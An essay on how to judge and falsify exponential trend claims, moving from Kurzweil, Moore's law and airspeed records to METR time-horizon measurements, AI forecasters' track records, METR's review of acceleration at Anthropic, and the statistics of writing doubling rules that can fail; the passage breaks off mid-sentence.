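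The physicist Theodore Modis argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural process that looks exponential follows an S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that single paradigms do but denied that the whole series does, and Modis's general rule doesn't predict when the series should level off. His other claim is more useful. He took the "knee" of Kurzweil's curve to be roughly the point where an S-curve starts to fall away from the exponential, and calculated that only about another tenfold growth remains from there, which matches the standard S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling. Testing this requires choosing a quantity and dating the knee, which is difficult because a pure exponential has no knee, and the place where it seems to turn upward depends on how the chart is drawn. If the quantity is computing per dollar and the knee was in 2001, the claim has failed, since the same money now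 buys thousands of times as much computing.

### The exchange with Tuomi

Tuomi found that Intel's chips improved irregularly, and mostly more slowly than the popular rule implies, which led to an exchange with Kurzweil in 2003. Arnold Kling, an economist who summarised Tuomi's work, noted that a doubling time closer to three years matters a great deal for long-range predictions like Kurzweil's. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. That is a ten-billion-fold increase, or about 33 doublings, in 26 years. At three years per doubling, the same increase would take until about 2123.

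Kurzweil replied that counting transistors was the wrong check, because his law concerned the price and performance of computing as a whole. He had already named speed per unit cost as the best measure in his 2001 essay, because it includes improvements in computer design as well as in chips. But his reply doesn't answer all of Tuomi's criticism, because Tuomi had also examined speed and price. Tuomi's figures for computer prices from 1976 to 1989 show much slower improvement than Kurzweil's chart, in which computing per dollar doubled in two years or less.

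Tuomi also attributed the improvements to demand, whereas Kurzweil's equations assume that spending on computers grows automatically. If demand weakens, the equations no longer predict the growth he claimed.

Other critics questioned the data points. Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends are predictive models or a game of connecting dots between arbitrarily chosen milestones. The choice of milestones matters most when Kurzweil counts paradigm shifts, because he decides what qualifies. His essay treats the move from relays to vacuum tubes as a new paradigm, but mentions CMOS, the circuit design behind nearly all modern chips, as an advance within an existing one.

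In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) complained that Kurzweil gave no reason for the dates he picked beyond exponential growth, and asked why he didn't say five years, or fifty. That is a fair question about Kurzweil's forecast of when scientists would understand the brain, but not about his forecasts for computers, which he derived from a formula and which people can now check.

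| Forecast in the 2001 essay | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moore's law ends by 2019 | Transistor counts per package were still close to the two-year line in 2024 |
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010 | The fastest in late 2010 reached about 2.6 × 10^15, and one passed the target in 2013 |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023 | A graphics card from late 2022, costing about $950 in 2001 money, did about 8 × 10^13 |

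The last forecast was too high by a factor of about 240, though the size of the miss depends on what counts as a calculation. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's chart switches from ordinary calculations to the simpler ones that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. If we count the card's low-precision operations, its speed rises to about 1.3 × 10^15, and the forecast is too high by a factor of 15. A trend claim is hard to refute when its unit changes partway through, because a defender can choose the count that fits better.

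He also predicted the end of Moore's law too early, and the three-dimensional circuits he expected to replace it have so far mostly extended it. These misses are evidence against his rates and dates, but not against his claim that a new paradigm always takes over, because he never said how long the gap between two paradigms may last.

### When the next engine did not help

The airspeed record followed Kurzweil's pattern for decades and then departed from it.

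| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 km/h |
| 1913 | Deperdussin | Piston | 204 km/h |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 km/h |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 km/h |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 km/h |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A | Jet | 3,530 km/h |

By the late 1930s propellers were approaching a limit, because they lose efficiency as their tips near the speed of sound. The speed record that a piston aircraft set in 1939 stood for thirty years among piston aircraft. Anyone who called this plateau a pause in aviation as a whole was right, since jets soon went much faster. The overall airspeed record doubled about every 13 years from 1913 to 1965.

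The SR-71 then raised the record by 6 percent in 1976, and nobody has broken it since. If the old rate had continued, the record in 2026 would be about 86,000 km/h, roughly twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The rocket-powered X-15 had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but a bomber carried it into the air, so it doesn't count for the official record. Including it would only move the start of the plateau back by nine years.

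Engineers were still developing new engines. In 2004 NASA flew the X-43A, a small uncrewed aircraft with a scramjet, at nearly ten times the speed of sound. The third premise of the argument was therefore true of aircraft, but the conclusion was false. Air friction at such speeds heats an aircraft severely, and satellites and missiles had taken over much of the work governments had wanted very fast planes to do. Restarting growth required both a new technology and a customer who would pay to use it for faster flight.

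One lasting plateau refutes the claim that new technologies end every stall, but it doesn't show how often plateaus last. Someone who called this plateau a pause in 1976 could still call it one today. Applying Lindy's law to the plateau itself gives about a 2 percent chance that it will end within the next year.

### Sound rescues and ad hoc ones

People who defend a trend rarely appeal to a general law like Kurzweil's. They usually add an auxiliary hypothesis that explains why this particular plateau doesn't count. In arguments about AI, five of these rescues are common:

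- The test was too easy, and a harder benchmark will reveal the progress.
- One method has run out, and a new paradigm will take over.
- The best models are unreleased, so the public record lags behind.
- The trend holds, but with a longer doubling time.
- The next step is late, and people need to wait.

Any of these could be true, so rescuing a trend is not a mistake in itself. In 1970, Imre Lakatos, who described how scientists protect their central theories with auxiliary hypotheses, proposed a way to sort such rescues. A change to a theory is progressive if it predicts something new that researchers then find, and ad hoc, or "degenerating" in his word, if it only explains away the failed prediction.

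Astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain Uranus's irregular orbit. This was progressive because they could work out from it where to look, and they found Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two astronomers who made that prediction, later proposed another unseen planet, named Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory. The proposal was testable, but nobody confirmed a sighting, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it. Lakatos's example of an ad hoc defence was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that revolution would come first in the most industrialised countries, and he accused them of devising explanations only after such predictions had failed.

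| Rescue | Sound if | Ad hoc if |
|---|---|---|
| Harder benchmark | Testers fix it before the next models appear, and those models then improve on it as predicted | Someone picks it afterwards because scores on it are rising |
| New paradigm | Someone names the method and what it will achieve | "Something will turn up" |
| Unreleased progress | Outsiders examine the models, or later releases match the claims | Nobody outside ever sees them |
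| Longer doubling time | Later readings fit the new rate | Each miss stretches the rate again |
| More waiting | Someone names the cause of the delay and when it will end | The wait has no end date |

When scores on a benchmark level off, people most often defend the trend by switching to a harder benchmark. This is usually reasonable, because a test on which every model scores close to 100 percent can't show further progress. But as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, scores on the new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one. A steep rise on the new test therefore doesn't establish that the old trend continued.

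Of the ways to rescue a trend claim, lengthening the doubling time is the easiest to abuse. Suppose a quantity doubles twice in one year and then never grows again. Its average doubling time is 6 months after the first year, 12 months after the second and 60 months after the tenth. As long as the quantity stays above its starting point, anyone can calculate a doubling time and say that the exponential is still going, only more slowly.

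Lakatos set no deadline for giving up a degenerating theory. He allowed scientists to stay with one in the hope that it would recover, as some have. Paul Feyerabend replied that if it is reasonable to wait, it may always be reasonable to wait a little longer, so Lakatos's standard never requires anyone to give up a theory. Lakatos answered that people may stick with a failing theory but must not hide its record. By the same rule, someone who has explained away three plateaus in a trend should say so when explaining the fourth.

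### The scaling wall of 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading developers were getting less than they had expected from larger pretraining runs. According to The Information, OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman answered in a post that there was no wall.

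Altman's post ruled nothing out, but a better defence was available. Two months before the reports, OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, and said that the model's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think before answering. If so, a model with more of both should do much better on mathematics and programming. In December OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had managed about 2 percent. Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that the results were well beyond what anyone had anticipated, though o3's slow release fell short of the expectations they created. The released model scored about 10 percent in Epoch AI's test, still five times the earlier best.

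By Lakatos's standard this rescue was sound, because its defenders could name the new method and the gain they predicted arrived within weeks. But it rescued only the claim that AI systems would keep improving, not the claim that larger pretraining runs would keep producing the gains they had before. OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing at the time and began to fall quickly again only in 2026. The reports were therefore right about pretraining, but readers who took them to mean that AI progress was ending were wrong. Both sides could claim to have won the argument because one used "scaling" to mean pretraining and the other used it to mean any use of more compute.

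### GPT-5 and a forecast on the record

GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, partly, according to Wildeford, because o1 and o3 had already surprised them. But METR's chart showed no plateau. The best time horizon rose by about half in the less than four months between o3 and GPT-5. That is a doubling time of about six and a half months, close to METR's original trend.

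In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes a fast scenario in which developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and got very large training runs to work. In that scenario, 50 percent time horizons might have reached eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over a quarter of that.

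Greenblatt revised his forecast rather than saying that the fast case was merely late. He noted that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, and that a single jump with o3 could explain the difference. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years or so, which would bring horizons of two working weeks around the start of 2028. He also cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to about 15 percent.

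A reader asked whether the post made too much of one release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run and held back better models. This argument defends the trend claim by appealing to unreleased progress, and here it had some independent support. In July, OpenAI had announced that an experimental model, which it did not plan to release for months, had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

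Greenblatt's revised rate also missed, this time by being too slow. Starting from GPT-5, a doubling every 170 days gives a horizon of just under five hours in early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for that model was more than twice as long, and even the low end of its range was above the projection.

Greenblatt continued to commit himself in advance. Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model made its employees four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took this to mean that the AI's help would be as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour. He thought this very unlikely, but said he would radically shorten his forecasts if he believed it. He expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. When METR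 estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, he said he had been seriously wrong.

His forecasting record over these 15 months is mixed. He erred once on the fast side and twice on the slow side, and we know by how much only because he wrote the numbers down. But none of his revisions was ad hoc, because each replaced a failed number with a new one that later readings could contradict.

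### What METR found inside Anthropic

People who defend a trend by citing unreleased models usually ask outsiders to take the company's word, but in autumn 2026 METR was able to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. The data covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic gave METR the names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for them.

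METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

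Anthropic stated in its public August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

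The claim that the public record lagged behind therefore passed a real test. The result is especially good evidence because, as thezvi notes, METR's team had not expected much acceleration. However, other people are limited in what they can verify because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

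The published part of the evidence allows more than one reading:

- Across different ways of doing the analysis, the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny.
- When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. METR also acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

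The philosopher Toby Ord offered another explanation. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-time jump. Allowing for the jump, he thought, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the published test scores. That may be true, but outsiders can't assess the redacted evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations of AI research had shown how uncertain such estimates are, checked the result against public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

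Ord's and METR's readings predict different gains over the next year. Suppose the old pace was 10 points a year and Anthropic gained 19 points in the past year. On METR's reading, it should gain about 19 more in the next year if nothing else changes. On Ord's, 5 of the 19 came from the jump, so it should gain about 14. As Anthropic releases more models, outsiders can compare the two predictions without seeing the redacted pages. Another very large training run would make the comparison harder, so Ord's supporters would need to say beforehand which runs count as large.

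The most dramatic figure in METR's report deserves little weight. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reported that METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

### Plateaus that fail to arrive

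People who announce a plateau can rescue their claims in the same ways, by moving the date or saying they had meant something other than what improved.

Moving the date of a predicted plateau is sound if there is a new reason for the change. *METR Time Horizons* attributes its forecast slowdown to the growing share of developers' spending that goes to reinforcement learning. If that share becomes large and growth doesn't slow, the forecast is wrong about the cause as well as the date. Someone who predicts a plateau next year, every year, will eventually be right if there is one, but the prediction carries no information because it would have been the same in any year.

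In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. This redefinition was progressive, though it looks like moving the goalposts, because it made a prediction that came true. If a machine can play chess by searching through enormous numbers of moves, chess programs should get much stronger without becoming able to do anything else, which is what happened over the next two decades.

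Reading tests had a similar outcome. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models had passed human scores on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. A sceptic who said that the benchmark didn't measure understanding was right, and others could confirm this by trying the models on something else.

The psychologist Gary Marcus is a harder case to judge. In March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and AI systems have since improved enormously. Marcus has replied that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling. He attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work, and says this progress vindicates combining neural networks with symbolic methods. He had already recommended that combination in the essay, so he did not invent the distinction between it and pure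 scaling afterwards.

The evidence for Marcus's explanation is mixed. Tools clearly help, and their contribution is hard to separate from that of better models. But OpenAI said that its Olympiad model of July 2025 worked without tools, and pretraining loss began falling quickly again in 2026, partly because of greater investment in compute. Marcus could attribute any success to the tools and any failure to the neural network, so the next advance can support his claim only if he says beforehand what a model without symbolic tools will be unable to do.

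He had already made a specific prediction in March 2024, that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 and no massive advance. Several developers caught up with GPT-4 that year, and GPT-5 did not appear. But he hadn't defined "massive advance", so it is unclear whether o1 and the announcement of o3 counted as massive advances.

Ramez Naam's case for a slowdown is easier to test because it relies on figures that OpenAI publishes about its own staff's use of AI. OpenAI's next few reports could prove him wrong, provided the company doesn't change its method again.

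*On January 1, 2030, There Will Be No AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a forecast for a date a little over three years away. It also claims that costs and compute have probably improved faster than Moore's law but that the models' "actual intelligence" has not. The post doesn't say how to measure actual intelligence, so a defender could accept every new result and still deny that the models had become more intelligent. The 2030 forecast could be defended in the same way unless its author says which tasks no AI system will be able to do on that day.

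## How to state a doubling rule that can fail

Every rescue of a trend claim uses something its author left open, such as which test counts, which models count or how long to wait. An author can settle these points before the results come in. The table shows these choices for a rule that someone could have written in January 2026. The rule uses METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and starts from Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR had just re-estimated at 320 minutes.

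| Part of the rule | Wording | Evasion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The 50 percent time horizon on METR's 228 tasks, run on the software METR used in January 2026 | Moving to another test or success rate after a bad reading |
| Models counted | Models open to the public, for which METR has published a horizon | "The best models are unreleased" |
| Starting reading | Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, 24 November 2025 | Picking whichever start makes the line fit |
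| Doubling time and band | 196 days, with a range of 162 to 223 | Stretching the doubling time after each miss |
| End date | 31 August 2027 | "Growth will resume" |
| Refutation rule | The best reading lies more than 1.4 doublings outside the band, and a repeat measurement agrees | Calling every miss noise |
| Saturation | A reading above 16 hours counts only as "at least 16". New tasks count once METR has run at least five models on both sets | Switching to a harder test because it shows more growth |
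| Suspension | The clock stops while a published agreement or law limits training at the leading developers | Blaming outside events afterwards |

Moore's 1965 forecast had a quantity, a rate and an end date. He mostly didn't need the other parts of a rule that can fail, because people can count the components on a chip almost without error, however many there are.

### What the rule measures

A time horizon depends on the testing software as well as the tasks. In January 2026 METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Chance differences between runs probably explain much of this, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old software. Someone who chose the software after seeing the results could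 raise or lower a model's horizon by a quarter of a doubling or more.

The success rate matters more. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β describes how steeply a system's chances fall as tasks get longer. Suppose one system has an h of four hours and a β of 1, which gives it an 80 percent horizon of one hour. Its successor has an h of eight hours and a β of 0.6. The 50 percent horizon has doubled, but the 80 percent horizon has fallen to about 48 minutes, so an optimist and a sceptic could each cite a real number. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's tasks, Marcus pointed out that this was true only at 50 percent, and that the same tasks left plenty of room at 80 or 95. He was right, and a rule written at 80 percent would have lasted longer.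 But a forecaster has to choose the level beforehand.

A doubling rule needs to define which models it covers, because METR doesn't test them all. METR warns readers not to treat its measurements page as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon. The rule also needs to specify whether unreleased models count, because the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when they are included. A rule can be based on either set, but outsiders can check only one based on public models.

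A rule that follows the best model tends to overstate ability, because the highest of several noisy readings is usually too high. If METR tested four equally able models and each reading could be off by a factor of two, the highest would on average be about 1.4 times the true value. This bias doesn't affect measured growth if METR tests about as many leading models at the end as at the start, but it creates false growth if METR tests more at the end. A record also can't fall, so a rule about records can fail only if the record stays flat or rises at the wrong speed.

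### How long a stall stays hidden

METR's readings are usually accurate to within a factor of two, which is one doubling up or down. Testing a doubling rule requires two readings, one at the start and one at the end. If their errors are independent, the error in the measured growth is the square root of 1² + 1², or about 1.4 doublings, and measured growth will be within that distance of the true growth about 95 percent of the time. The refutation rule in the table is based on this margin, which is a factor of about 2.7.

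Suppose a forecaster commits to a doubling time of exactly 196 days, or 3.6-fold growth a year, and the horizon stops growing the day the rule starts. The shortfall then increases by one doubling every 196 days. After about nine months it reaches 1.4 doublings, which puts the typical reading right at the limit, so the test detects the stall half the time. After about 18 months it reaches 2.8 doublings, and the test misses the stall only if an error overstates the horizon by more than 1.4 doublings, so it detects the stall about 97% of the time.

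With a doubling time of 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023, the same stall shows up sooner.

| | 196 days | 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| Growth predicted in one year | 3.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Prediction after one year, from 320 minutes | 19 hours | 37 hours |
| Readings after one year that break the rule | Below 7.3 or above 52 hours | Below 13.8 or above 98 hours |
| Test catches a complete stall half the time | After 9 months | After 6 months |
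| Test catches a complete stall almost always | After 18 months | After 12 months |

A rule that predicts faster doubling is easier to refute, because if progress stalls, the gap between forecast and results grows more quickly. Giving a range of doubling times makes a rule harder to refute, because results must fall short of even the slowest rate in the range. METR's range for the 196-day doubling time is 162 to 223 days. Testing against 223 days, it takes about 21 months to be almost certain of detecting a stall, and the end date in the example allows for that. The range for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which covers anything from 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold growth in a year. Testing against 161 days takes 15 months, compared with 12 months for 131 days.

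A slowdown is much harder to detect than a stall. If the doubling time went back from 131 days to 196, the shortfall would grow by only about 0.9 doublings a year. With two readings, the chance of detecting it would be 50% after a year and a half and would approach certainty only after three years. Someone who announces a few months after a release that progress has slowed by a third can't have learned it from two readings of this quality. Averaging four independent readings at each end would halve the limit and therefore all of these delays.

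Whether a model breaks a doubling rule can depend on the starting measurement. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. Counted from Opus 4.5, the exact 196-day rule predicted about 7 hours and allowed up to 18, so Opus 4.6 doesn't break it. Counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had re-estimated at one hour, the rule predicted 3.4 hours and allowed up to 9, so Opus 4.6 breaks it. At the fastest rate in METR's range, the limit counted from Sonnet rises to 11.7 hours, and Opus 4.6 exceeds it by only minutes. The rule has to specify its starting measurement because people could otherwise choose one after seeing the result.

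Frequent checking also makes it more likely that a sound rule will fail by bad luck. A sound rule has about a 2.5 percent chance of failing on the low side in each test, so the chance of at least one such failure in ten independent tests is 22 percent. The repeat measurement in the table removes most of this risk, in line with Popper's demand that a deviation be reproducible.

### Errors that cancel

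The calculation overstates the uncertainty in the growth rate because it treats the two errors as independent. An error that multiplies every reading by the same number, such as timing all the tasks with slow testers, doesn't change the measured growth.

Some of the error from the choice of tasks also cancels, because the models at the start and the end of the rule take the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI systems, both readings are too high. METR's error ranges include this error, since METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing its task families, tasks and attempts at random. If half the variance of each reading is shared in this way, the limit falls from 1.4 doublings to one. A complete stall under the 196-day rule would then be detected half the time after six and a half months and almost always after thirteen.

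Some shared errors don't cancel fully. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting program mistakenly included an extra penalty term that affected estimates across the whole chart. Because METR fits each system's curve separately, the penalty needn't have changed every horizon by the same factor.

Errors in estimated human completion times don't cancel out if they grow with task length, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the estimates for the other 26 are too long, they always push the final measurement up, so widening the rule's limits doesn't fix the problem. A forecaster could instead collect more timed attempts or restrict the rule to tasks that people have timed.

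### Forecast bands that widen with time

So far the arithmetic has assumed that progress runs exactly along its line and that only the measurements scatter. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a less tidy assumption on the costs of many products. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

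y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is the shock. With an ordinary trend line, the cost returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the bad year ended, so the shocks add up.

This changes how far a forecast can be trusted. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

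τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated yearly drift, which recurs every year. If the drift is estimated from five yearly changes (m = 5), the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this sum, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

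Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. From cost records for 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each based on five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula says, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model implied. Letting part of each shock carry over into the following year accounted for the difference. Using more past data improved the forecasts. Long-range forecasts were slightly too optimistic, though the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of eleven years or less.

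The method produces claims that can fail. For example, Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of solar panel prices, which had fallen about 10 percent a year, to estimate a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

However, the researchers weakened the test by dropping technologies that didn't clearly improve, such as nuclear power and crude oil. They judged improvement from each complete record, including the years they were treating as unknown. Their bands therefore describe trends that held up reasonably well over the whole record, and someone looking at a young trend doesn't yet know whether it belongs to that group.

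Naming a cause also doesn't necessarily narrow the forecast band. The follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, found that when a forecast based on the calendar was far off, one based on cumulative production was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

Under this model, a doubling rule for time horizons would take much longer to fail. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Extending their two fitted curves to a quantity that doubles every 196 days gives typical yearly shocks of between 0.9 and 1.4 doublings. If the drift is estimated from six yearly changes, a complete stall would have an even chance of breaking the rule after a year and a half with the lower figure, and after about four years with the higher. These estimates are rough because no technology in their data improved nearly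 so fast. METR's early record looks steadier than they suggest, since a straight line explained 98 percent of the variation, but it covers only six years and the slope changed soon afterwards. A forecaster who thinks progress itself follows a random walk can reasonably use a wider band, as long as the rule states the size of the shocks from the start.

### When the test runs out

The upper limit of the example rule from January 2026 passed 16 hours within a month. METR's tasks can't give reliable readings beyond that, so growth far above the band could no longer refute the rule. The rule also requires a best reading of at least 15 hours on 31 August 2027, and METR put Mythos Preview at about 16 hours in May 2026. The best reading to date can't go down, so from then on the rule couldn't fail at all on those tasks. A rule with the 131-day doubling time and the same start would also have survived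 and become impossible to refute on them, so METR's 228 tasks could no longer help anyone choose between the two.

Saturation also makes readings just before the limit less precise. Lee concluded from the range for Opus 4.6 that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as getting harder to measure as well as improving.

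METR has to bring in harder tasks, and a new set is a new instrument. The January change of tasks shows how much that can matter, because METR scored a number of models on both sets:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

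On the new tasks, the estimate for the older model fell and the estimates for the newer ones rose. From that version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, there are four doublings on the old tasks and almost six on the new ones. This pair is an extreme case, but the overall trend changed too. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set an improvement.

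Those two doubling times describe largely the same models. A forecaster who had promised 165 days on the old tasks and then switched to the new ones would gain about 1.5-fold growth a year without any change in the models. Scoring some models on both sets prevents this, because it shows how the doubling time on one set translates to the other. The promise then changes by that amount. These models have to differ in strength, since a single model would show only a shift in level. A few should be well below the old tasks' limit, where the old scores are still reliable. The forecaster then counts doublings on the old tasks up to the changeover and on the new tasks after it, and adds them together.

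One person's working time may stop being a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR has pointed out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long software project and nearly always split one that takes years. A colleague of hers proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. The two measures have been close so far. If they diverge, horizons measured in one person's time could rise sharply because long projects are bundles of shorter ones. A doubling rule that covers such projects therefore has to specify whether it uses one person's working time or a team's calendar time.

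### Events that suspend the rule

Developers might slow down on purpose. thezvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that an agreement among the laboratories or government action could slow progress, which would lengthen forecasts. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for limits based on perplexity would be an agreement of this kind. A three-month halt would leave progress about 0.7 doublings behind the 131-day rule, half the margin that refutes it, even though the causes of growth might be intact.

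Excluding such cases is reasonable but easy to abuse. The suspending event should be something outsiders can date without looking at the trend, such as a signed agreement or a law taking effect. "Developers became more cautious" is not good enough, because any slow year could be put down to caution. The clause should suspend the rule only while the limit applies, and extend the rule's period by the same length of time.

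Falls in spending are a harder case. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Someone could add a clause suspending the rule whenever spending stops growing. But running out of money is one of the main ways exponential growth ends, and a rule that excludes it predicts much less. The honest course is to present the conditional rule as a different claim, "the horizon doubles every 196 days as long as training spending grows at least threefold a year", and to accept that it doesn't apply in years when spending grows more slowly.

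### Forecasts already on the record

Few real forecasts have all of these parts, but some have enough of them to score.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. This didn't contradict her forecast, which was for December, but reaching her median would now take only one more doubling in ten months. Even at one doubling every 196 days, 12 hours in February would become 38 by the end of December. Cotra soon wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She relied more on Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time than on the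 12-hour estimate, which she didn't take literally.

She could tell so early that she was wrong because she had given a number, a date and a spread. Her new forecast also has a quantity and a date, but it is harder to check because METR may not be able to build tasks long enough to measure such horizons by the end of the year, a doubt she raised herself.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years and included dated numerical predictions. The group graded its own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 percent by the middle of 2025, compared with a predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's yearly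 revenue was about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June, as predicted.

That assessment depended on two things the scenario had left open. First, the 65 percent comes from averaging categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, partly because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group gives a sensible reason for preferring categories, but it chose the weights after the results were in. Second, the time-horizon chart published with the scenario contained an error. Progress in the 80 percent horizon ran at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against that chart, and at 1.04 times when measured against a corrected curve from the same model. The group reported both figures. On a strict reading, the forecast missed, because the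 published chart is the commitment.

The milestones for 2026 come due within weeks, and they point in different directions:

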